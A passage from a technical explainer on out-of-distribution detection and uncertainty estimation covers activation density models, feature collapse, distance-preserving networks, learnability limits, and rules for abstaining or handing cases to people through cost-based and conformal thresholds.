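‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(*S*₁ + *S*₂ − 2(*S*₁*S*₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones. As a reference, they also measured the distance for the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. Lower is better:

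| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| GLP, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | – |
| GLP, 0.9 billion parameters | 0.61 | – |
| GLP, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.55 | – |
| GLP, 3.3 or 3.4 billion parameters | 0.53 | 5.93 |

GLP had a better Fréchet distance than the autoencoder, even though the autoencoder started from real activations. But this distance depends only on means and covariances, so samples from a single Gaussian fitted to the activations should score about as well as real ones. The measure therefore can't show that GLP has learned more than a Gaussian model would.

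In a second, more convincing test, Luo and colleagues mixed each real activation half and half with noise, used GLP to remove the noise, and put the result back into the 8-billion-parameter model. This raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. GLP could not have filled in the missing details so well without learning a good deal about which activations are realistic.

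GLP also improves predictably with more computation. If *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, its loss follows

*L*(*C*) = 0.52 + 435.1 · *C*^(−0.169)

Using 60 times as much computation halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52. The largest GLP for the smaller Llama model used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76. The loss has a floor because different combinations of activation and noise can produce the same mixture, so even a perfect model could not always predict the right direction.

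Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss under GLP might flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations, but they did not test this, and nobody seems to have published a test since. The obvious score would be GLP's error on an activation averaged over many random draws of noise, because a single draw could be unusually easy or hard.

A simple case suggests that this score could also suffer from the likelihood paradox. Suppose the activations follow a standard Gaussian and the model is perfect. In an equal mixture of activation and noise, the two are interchangeable, so the best prediction of their difference is zero. The expected loss for a feature with value *h* is then 1 + *h*². This averages 2 over familiar activations but is only 1 for a vector of zeros. The score would therefore rate that vector as more familiar than almost any real activation. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so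 the effect may be weaker, but a test of GLP as a detector should examine unusually low losses as well as high ones.

Changes to the language model could also affect detection. When Luo and colleagues repeated the reconstruction test on a version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, prediction loss increased by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the original model. GLP still worked fairly well, but the further training had made the activations somewhat less like those GLP was trained on, so a threshold set on the original model might raise more false alarms on the new one. The computation required is another obstacle, since the best GLP for the smaller Llama model has about three times as many parameters as the model it would monitor.

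## When unfamiliar inputs produce familiar features

All the novelty scores described so far rely on unfamiliar inputs producing unfamiliar activations. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart and can discard any information that doesn't help. If the discarded information is what made an input unusual, the input's features will resemble those of familiar inputs. This is called feature collapse, and a detector that uses only those features can't recover the lost information.

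### How features collapse

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, and the second is close to zero for both. A network that keeps only the first number classifies these inputs perfectly, but it also maps (1, 100) to the same feature as (1, 0). Any detector that uses only that feature must therefore give both inputs the same score. Softmax confidence has the same problem, because the final layer computes the logits from the features.

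Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which makes unfamiliar inputs more likely to produce familiar features. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) analyze a linear model with two classes. Weights on directions that don't separate the classes add to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution can ignore those directions completely.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from a region with no training data ended up in the same place as one of the classes.

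Li and colleagues, whose paper argues that out-of-distribution detection methods answer the wrong questions, trained a classifier on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it was 95% accurate on those classes. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. To recognize cats, the network only had to separate them from airplanes and trucks, and the features it used for that probably applied to dogs as well.

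### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A network would avoid collapse if distances between inputs carried over to their features. The bi-Lipschitz condition requires this for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′:

*K*₁ · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*e*(*x*), *e*(*x*′)) ≤ *K*₂ · *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *e*(*x*) is the feature vector, *d* is a distance, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have distant features. The upper bound keeps small changes to the input from causing large jumps in the features, which would make the network generalise badly.

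The usual way to approximate the condition combines residual connections with spectral normalisation. A layer with a residual connection computes *x* + *f*(*x*), where *x* is its input and *f* is a learned function. Spectral normalisation rescales the weight matrices in *f* to limit how much *f* can stretch distances. If *f* multiplies distances by at most some *c* less than 1, it can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs. The layer as a whole then multiplies the distance between them by a factor between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*.

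With *c* = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart will be between 5 and 15 apart after one layer. After ten layers, they could be anywhere from 0.01 to 577 apart, so the guarantee is very weak. In real networks, the distance should usually stay well within these extremes.

The guarantee is often missing altogether. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) set the limit for each layer's weights to 3 in one experiment. A function that can stretch distances by a factor of more than 1 can cancel the whole difference between two inputs, so the lower bound disappears. Having fewer features than pixel values also prevents the condition from holding for every possible image, though the condition could still hold among realistic photographs. One network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features, and no continuous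 function can do this without giving some different inputs identical features.

Details of the architecture matter too. Ordinary ResNets shrink the image at several points, where the residual connection passes on only one pixel from each block of four. Mukhoti and colleagues made it pass on the block's average instead. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step between layers, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so they limited it as well.

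Three early methods combined such constraints with a special output layer:

- DUQ measures the distance to the nearest class centre. It encourages the bi-Lipschitz condition with a penalty on the network's gradients, which is slower than spectral normalisation and less stable.
- SNGP ends in an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty is meant to grow with distance from the training data. With its approximation, however, uncertainty shrinks even in regions without data as the training set grows.
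- DUE, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses a different approximation that avoids this shrinkage.

DUE had an AUROC of 0.958 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.876 for the same kind of output layer on an unconstrained network. A related output layer had an AUROC of 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498 without it. But the unconstrained networks also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the difference.

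### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that the special output layers were unnecessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), keeps the ordinary softmax layer:

1. Train a classifier that has residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the training features of each class, with its own mean and covariance matrix.
3. For a new input, add up the densities under all the Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is.
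4. If the total density is low, treat the input as unfamiliar. If it is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

DDU therefore uses density for epistemic uncertainty and entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this division by using each score to select which handwritten digits to label, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A network trained on the digits selected by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. With softmax entropy, which is high for ambiguous digits however many the network has seen, accuracy peaked at about 50%.

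They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC for detecting three other datasets, averaged over 25 training runs:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Feature density without spectral normalisation | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
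| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did about as well as an ensemble, which was the strongest common method in 2021 but needs five times as many networks. How much spectral normalisation helps is less clear. It accounts for about half of DDU's improvement over softmax entropy on house numbers, but feature density alone accounts for most of the improvement on the other two datasets.

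In a network without residual connections, adding spectral normalisation raised the AUROC on house numbers only from 0.893 to 0.896, and an ensemble of such networks reached 0.928. DDU also did poorly on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.63 for two ResNets. These scores were better than those of softmax entropy, which was close to guessing, but too low to be of much use.

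In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic doubt about whether these methods work because they preserve distances. If so, stronger regularisation should give better uncertainty estimates. They varied its strength in four methods, and the estimates clearly improved with it in only one. That method trains the network so that a decoder can reconstruct the input from its features, and doesn't preserve distances.

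Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of distance measure. Spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much images differ in what they show. Shifting a photograph of a cat slightly to one side can change the pixels more than giving the cat a dog's face. A network could therefore satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition well and still place the dog-faced cat closer to the original photograph than the shifted version is.

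### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

A detector can also miss an unfamiliar input whose features are distinctive, if it gives those features too little weight. Li and colleagues try to measure how much each problem contributes. They train a linear classifier, the oracle, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A real detector has no such examples, so they use the oracle's AUROC to estimate the best that any detector could do with those features. If the oracle reached 0.92 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.75, for instance, they would attribute 0.08 of the distance's 0.25 shortfall from a perfect score to indistinguishable features. The other 0.17 would be avoidable in principle.

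The oracle is linear, so it isn't a strict upper bound. Suppose a single feature is −1 for cats, 1 for dogs and 0 for airplanes. A linear classifier on this feature has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting airplanes, but the distance to the nearest class mean detects them perfectly. Linear classifiers are much more powerful with hundreds of features, so the estimate is probably reasonable, but some of the error counted as unavoidable may be avoidable.

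Much of the avoidable error comes from irrelevant features. If the familiar data has 512 independent features with variance 1, its squared Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of 32. An unfamiliar input shifted by 3 in one feature adds only 9 to its expected distance, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. With only the 32 most relevant features, the standard deviation would be 8 and the same shift would be easier to detect.

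Li and colleagues found the relevant directions by running principal component analysis on familiar and OOD features together. They kept the number of components that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet classifiers, and it closed almost all of the avoidable gap for the two vision transformers.

However, the best directions depend on what the detector is meant to find. The 32 directions that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object, made it worse at detecting textures and nature photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, brought little or no improvement for the vision transformers. Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data,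 the oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD.

### Whether the approach is misspecified

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained on familiar data to detect OOD inputs is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". They tried several fixes:

- Combining features with softmax confidence did not consistently beat using either one alone.
- Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of OOD images, improved detection of most new classes. It also lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
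- An extra "other" class worked only for inputs like its training examples. With keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "other", the network recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

A better density model isn't a reliable fix either, because the ideal score for an input *x* is the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*), and a density model supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The true density of the familiar inputs ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far below 0 ranks larger values as less familiar, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

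The same thing happened with real features. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all features alike, the density model fitted ImageNet worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

These results show that no score fitted to familiar data is reliable for every kind of unfamiliar input, but the best distance scores in Kim and Yoon's tests did detect far OOD images well. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks is also an extreme case, because a network that must separate a thousand classes has to keep much more information. Li and colleagues find that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

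The large gain from choosing the right directions gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that the features often contain the information a detector needs. Designers who know roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect could recover part of that information. The criticism is strongest when they don't know, as in self-driving, because they can't check which unfamiliar inputs will produce familiar features.

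### Collapse and the prediction of errors

Feature collapse matters less if the goal is to predict errors. Suppose a classifier ignores unusual lighting, as it should, and produces the same features for an oddly lit photograph of a cat as for an ordinary one. A novelty detector misses the unusual photograph, but the classifier still correctly labels it a cat.

Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Softmax confidence accepted 96% of the examples from an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset built from image captions. But that dataset poses the same task in a different kind of text, so the network could classify many of the examples correctly, and in that case accepting them would be the right decision.

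Inputs from new classes are different because every answer to them is wrong. If dogs have the same features as cats, an error predictor can at best learn how often the answer "cat" is wrong for those features. With 10 dogs for every 990 cats, it could correctly predict an error rate of 1%, which might satisfy a user. If dogs become as common as cats, the true error rate rises to 50%, but the predictor cannot detect the change from the features. The argument therefore works for new versions of familiar classes, and for new classes as long as they stay rare.

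Preventing collapse can make errors harder to predict, because the features also respond to changes that don't affect the answer. Postels and colleagues measured how well several scores separate right answers from wrong ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. DDU had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for softmax entropy and 0.85 for an ensemble. In a driving simulator where the time of day and the weather changed, DDU scored 0.47, worse than guessing, while softmax confidence scored 0.85. SNGP, the only one of these single-network methods that takes its uncertainty from the network's predictions, was also the only one to beat softmax entropy on both sets of corrupted photographs they used for classification.

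### The effect of the training recipe

How much a network's features reveal about unfamiliar inputs also depends on its training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers were all ResNet-50s trained on the same images, and only the training recipe differed.

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers make better detectors, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to a point. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy until about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for others.

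Modern training recipes seem to cause the decline by compressing the features. MixUp, for example, trains the network on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Both can make a classifier more accurate, but Krumpl and colleagues found that such recipes compress the feature space and make familiar and OOD inputs overlap more.

The combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Only the type of OOD data explained more, at 34%. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the original recipe, probably because their designers developed them on it. A detector's rank on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on a network trained differently. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at many layers with those in the training data, was among the steadiest. Its AUROC was on average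 only 1.7 points lower than with the original recipe.

A detector can be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs but poor at finding errors on familiar ones. GRAM was nearly the best detector of OOD inputs overall, but its AUROC for finding the classifiers' mistakes on familiar images was 0.50, the same as guessing. On that task, softmax confidence reached 0.85 and nearest neighbours 0.63.

### Networks trained on a single domain

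Collapse can be especially severe when all the training images look alike. A network trained to classify tissue slides is given only slides, so it can learn the task without representing what distinguishes a slide from other images. Yang and colleagues call the result domain-sensitivity collapse and studied it on eight datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food.

They measured collapse by the effective rank of the features. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction *i*, the effective rank is

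exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Effective rank measures roughly how many directions a network's features vary in, so variance spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six types of colon tissue, their effective rank was only 5.2. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, which vary a lot within each class.

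Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much nearest-neighbour scores can differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the features of both lie almost entirely in the directions that separate the classes, and are similar along those directions, the two sets of scores must be numerically close. Detection can still succeed, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If one set of scores were all 0.001 and the other all 0.002, a threshold between them would separate the sets perfectly.

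Some signal seems to survive. In 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed datasets, OOD images had more activity outside the main directions than familiar images did. This may be why the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions with little variance, did better than nearest neighbours. When set to catch 95% of images from other domains, it wrongly flagged 25.6% of familiar images, compared with 35.0% for nearest neighbours and 51.3% for softmax confidence.

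Yang and colleagues address this by adding a second task during training. They take features from DINOv2, a frozen "teacher" network trained on a wide variety of images, and remove the directions that separate the classes. The base network learns to predict what remains while also learning its usual task. The teacher isn't needed after training, so the base network runs as fast as before.

The share of familiar images that each detector flags, at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, changed as follows with the Mahalanobis distance:

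| Network | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Frozen teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The remedy helps in both cases, but new classes from the same domain remain very hard to detect. The frozen teacher alone is far better than either version of the base network at detecting images from other domains. A hospital that can run a second network might do best to use the teacher to detect images that aren't tissue slides.

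Collapse can occur even when training starts from a good network. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the single-domain datasets, the share of familiar images flagged in the test with other domains rose from 1.1% to 22.3%.

### Limits on learning from familiar data

Some limits apply however the designers train the network. Suppose each input has one feature, whose values for familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all new inputs are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar ones all fall within one tenth of this range, but the designers don't know which tenth. If they knew, they could reject every input in it and misjudge only 5% of all new inputs, the familiar ones that fall there.

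Without this knowledge, a detector that rejects a fraction *r* of the range wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of familiar inputs. Averaged over the ten possibilities, it also wrongly accepts a fraction 1 − *r* of unfamiliar ones. Its average error rate is

½*r* + ½(1 − *r*) = ½

The detector must therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the ten cases. Additional familiar data would not help, because it looks the same in all of them.

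*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) studies such limits within PAC learning, a mathematical theory of when learning from examples can succeed. Roughly, OOD detection is learnable if one method, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. Fang finds a condition that any learnable problem must meet and proves that several kinds of problem do not meet it.

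Detection fails in the example because familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Feature collapse creates this kind of overlap in the features even when the original images don't overlap, so it can be impossible to tell the two kinds of input apart from their features when it would be possible from the images.

The theory also includes some positive results. Fang gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical settings, and a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), develops them further. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker requirement called non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to differ from case to case instead of setting one limit for all. For instance, if unfamiliar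 inputs lie just outside the familiar range, a smaller gap takes more data to find, but some finite amount is enough for any given gap. The weaker requirement would not help in the example with ten cases, where no amount of familiar data is enough.

Reducing each input to a single score also limits detectors. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that for nearly any score, at least two other data sources produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar data. They construct these sources by making some familiar inputs more common and others with the same score less common. For example, if a certain cat and a certain dog have the same score, the distribution of scores stays the same when the cat becomes more common and the dog becomes less common by the same amount.

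Sources built this way contain only familiar inputs in new proportions, so failing to detect them may do little harm. Jaziri and colleagues focus more on distinguishing kinds of unfamiliar input, since a blurred photograph might need sharpening while a new class calls for retraining. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, the usual scores separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones well but were much worse at telling the unfamiliar kinds apart. Their method therefore describes each input with several statistics instead of one.

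## Turning a score into a decision to act, abstain or hand over

Once a detector has scored a case, the system can give the network's answer, give no answer, call a stronger model or pass the case to a person. The best choice depends on the drawbacks of each option and on how likely the network is to be wrong.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. If the network is wrong with probability *r* on some input, answering costs *rL* on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

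*r* > *c* / *L*

Chow's rule, from the 1970 analysis of the reject option, is to hand a case over when the expected cost of accepting the network's answer exceeds the cost of a review. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs a hospital 100, and a review by a doctor who is always right costs 5. The hospital should then review every scan with an error probability above 5%. For four scans with error probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10% and 40%, it should accept the network's answer on the first two and review the other two, at an expected cost of 1 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 15. Accepting all four answers would have an expected cost of 55, and reviewing all four would cost 20.

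Real doctors and stronger models also make mistakes. If the replacement is wrong with probability *r*′ on the same input, handing over pays when

*r* − *r*′ > *c* / *L*

For the scan with a 40% error probability, a stronger model that costs 1 and is wrong 10% of the time has an expected cost of 11. A doctor who costs 5 and is wrong 2% of the time is the better choice, with an expected cost of 7. Handing over a coin toss only adds to the cost, because everyone is wrong half the time. A detector trained on the base network's errors estimates that network's error probability, *r*, but not *r*′, the error probability after handing over. The stronger model's average error rate is a poor substitute for *r*′, because inputs that are hard for one model are often hard for the other.

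Chow's rule also needs a probability, which not every detector supplies. An error predictor estimates *r* directly, but a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 does not correspond to any particular chance of error. Costs can be just as hard to obtain. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) note in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that the costs of errors and rejections often come in different units. A common alternative is a fixed budget, which only requires the detector to rank cases. If doctors can review 50 of every 1,000 scans, the hospital sends them the 5% with the highest scores.

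### False alarms when errors are rare

A detector with a good AUROC may still not be worth using, because AUROC doesn't depend on how often the network makes errors. Suppose a network makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. A detector that catches 80% of errors and raises alarms on 5% of correct answers gives 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about one alarm in four is real. If the network made 200 errors instead, the same detector, with the same AUROC, would give 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, so four in five would be real.

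A detector may be worth using even if only one in four of its alarms is real. At the hospital's prices, and assuming the doctor is always right, the 20 errors would cost 2,000 without a detector. With it, the 4 missed errors cost 400 and the 65 reviews cost 325, for a total of 725. If each review cost 50, the total would be 3,650, which is more than the cost without the detector. Chow's rule, applied to the average alarm, means that the alarms save money only if the share that are real, here 25%, is above *c*/*L*.

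Two detectors with the same AUROC can also suit different purposes. Suppose detector A scores half of the errors above every correct answer and spreads the other half evenly among the correct answers. Detector B scores half of the correct answers below every error and spreads the other half evenly among the errors. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. In the example with 20 errors, A can catch 10 of them with no false alarms, while B would raise about 245 false alarms to catch the same number. But B can clear 490 correct answers without missing any errors, which A cannot do. A is better when doctors have little time for reviews, and B is better when missing an error is unacceptable.

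### Conformal calibration

Designers who can't quantify the harm of errors may still know how many false alarms they can tolerate. Conformal calibration turns this tolerance into a threshold. It is an application of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). In the more common application, a classifier returns a set of labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with several labels can be a reason to ask a person.

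For an alarm, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an allowed false-alarm rate *α*.
2. Collect the detector's scores on *n* held-out cases that the network got right, and sort them.
3. Set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is above the threshold.

With 199 successful cases and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, *k* = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If the next successful case is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks in the combined list. It raises a false alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%, and ties can only lower that probability.

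The calculation uses *n* + 1 because the new case is part of the ranking. A threshold at the 189th smallest score would allow a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. The formula also requires at least 19 cases for an allowance of 5% and 99 for an allowance of 1%. With 18 cases and an allowance of 5%, *k* would be 19, but there is no 19th score, so only an infinite threshold would be safe.

If a new successful case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the probability that it raises an alarm is guaranteed to be at most *α*. This is different from the probability that an alarm is false. In the hospital example, 5% of correct answers raised an alarm, but 75% of the alarms were false.

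The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that returned random numbers would satisfy it while missing about 95% of failures. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, but its usefulness depends on how good the score is.

To limit missed failures, designers can set the alarm threshold using recorded failures alone. With 199 recorded failures, a system that raises an alarm at or above the 20th-lowest of their scores has at most a 10% chance of missing a new failure, provided the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones. This threshold does not limit false alarms, and few systems have that many recorded failures.

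The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets and all kinds of successful cases. With 199 independent cases, the rate for a single calibration set has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be surprising. With 1,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 percentage points.

False alarms may be far more common for some kinds of input than for others. If sphynx cats make up 0.1% of the photographs, the detector could wrongly flag all of them and still meet an overall limit of 5% on false alarms. Designers can set a separate threshold for each group if they have enough calibration cases, but *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can generally give an exact guarantee for every individual input.

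### Exchangeability and shift

Cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card affects which ones can come next. Video frames often aren't exchangeable. If 199 calibration frames come from ten videos, a frame from an eleventh video may differ from all of them in lighting or viewpoint, so its score is not equally likely to take every place in the ranking.

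A novelty detector's limit on false alarms can fail on inputs unlike its calibration data, which it is meant to catch, depending on what counts as a false alarm. A 5% limit on alarms for *familiar inputs* still holds when unfamiliar inputs arrive, because it covers only familiar ones. But if the limit is on alarms for *correct answers*, the detector can exceed it by flagging unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right. For example, if a detector calibrated to a 5% rate on ordinary photographs flagged all of Guérin and colleagues' slightly brightened ones, every one that the classifier got right would be a false alarm.

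Xu and colleagues found that, on real robots, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly all successful runs when conditions changed. *SAFE* (2025), which calibrated its detector on some robot tasks and tested it on others, reports a false-alarm rate above the chosen one on three of five benchmarks.

A shift can also lower the scores. For example, a Mahalanobis detector measured filtered recordings of brain activity as closer to its training data than the originals. Lower scores lead to fewer false alarms, but the detector may miss more failures.

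The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on successful cases from the new setting, if there are enough of them. Another is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. This requires estimating how much more common each kind of case has become, and it can't help with inputs unlike any in the calibration set.

### Thresholds that change over time

A robot's detector produces a new score every few moments, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the scores were independent and the false-alarm rate were 5% per step, the detector would raise at least one false alarm in 99.4% of successful 100-step runs. Scores from neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% per step does not limit it to 5% for the whole run.

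Xu and colleagues, whose robot detector uses the logpZO score, calibrate on whole runs instead. They split the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score *μ*ₜ at each time *t* and a measure of spread *s*ₜ. For each run in the second group, they find the largest amount by which its score rises above the average, measured in units of the spread. Conformal calibration on these largest deviations gives a number *h*, and the threshold at time *t* is

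*μ*ₜ + *h* · *s*ₜ

A run crosses this threshold at some point only if its largest deviation exceeds *h*. Each run therefore counts as one case, and the 5% limit applies to the whole run.

For example, suppose the average score is 0.2 with a spread of 0.05 while the robot reaches for a cup, and 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 while it lifts the cup. If *h* = 2, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, so a score of 0.6 would raise an alarm during the reach but not during the lift. This works well only if runs keep roughly the same pace, since a slow robot may still be reaching when the lifting threshold takes effect.

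Whole runs also take a lot of work to collect. In some of their hardware tests, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 successful runs for calculating *h*, too few for any finite threshold to guarantee a 5% limit.

Adaptive methods adjust the threshold while the system is in use. One simple rule raises it by 0.95*γ* after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.05*γ* after each success without an alarm, where *γ* is a chosen step size. The changes cancel out when one success in 20 raises a false alarm. After *T* successes with *F* false alarms, the threshold has moved by *γ*(*F* − 0.05*T*), so

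*F*/*T* − 0.05 = (total movement of the threshold) / (*γT*)

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't end up much more than 1 away from where it started, because a threshold above 1 triggers no alarms and so stops rising, while a threshold below 0 triggers a false alarm on every success and so rises each time. With *γ* = 0.1 and 1,000 successes, the false-alarm rate is therefore within about one percentage point of 5%, even if the successes are not exchangeable.

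This is a limit on the long-run average, so there could still be many false alarms in a row just after a shift. The rule also depends on knowing which alarms were false, but if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. A system could instead adjust the threshold to keep the rate of all alarms at 5%, but the threshold would then rise when failures became common, and the system would miss more of them. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the allowed error rate during use but leave it for future work.

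### The optimal rule for errors and unfamiliar inputs

A system that receives both familiar and OOD inputs has two reasons to reject a case. Franc and colleagues extend Chow's rule to cover both. Let *π* be the share of OOD inputs, and let *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) and *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*) be the densities of familiar and OOD inputs at *x*. A wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1, rejecting a familiar input costs *c*, and answering an OOD input costs *d* more than rejecting it. If rejecting an OOD input is free, the expected costs at *x* are proportional to

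- answering: (1 − *π*) *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) *r*(*x*) + *π* *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*) *d*
- rejecting: (1 − *π*) *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) *c*

where *r*(*x*) is the probability that the network is wrong if *x* is familiar. Dividing both by (1 − *π*) *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) shows that the system should reject when

*r*(*x*) + *d* · *π*/(1 − *π*) · *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*)/*p*ᵢₙ(*x*) > *c*

With no OOD inputs, the middle term disappears and Chow's rule remains. Suppose *c* = 0.1, *d* = 1 and 1% of inputs are OOD. Suppose also that an input has a 4% probability of error and is eight times as common among OOD inputs as among familiar ones. The two terms are 0.04 and 0.081. Each is below *c*, but their sum is 0.121, so the system should reject the input. If only 0.1% of inputs were OOD, the sum would be 0.048 and the system should answer.

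*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives an equivalent rule and shows why softmax confidence can't replace it. Suppose one photograph has a 45% chance of showing a cat, 45% a dog and 10% an airplane, and another has chances of 5%, 5% and 90%. An ideal cat-dog classifier divides all the probability between cat and dog, so it gives both photographs a confidence of 50%, and no confidence threshold can separate them.

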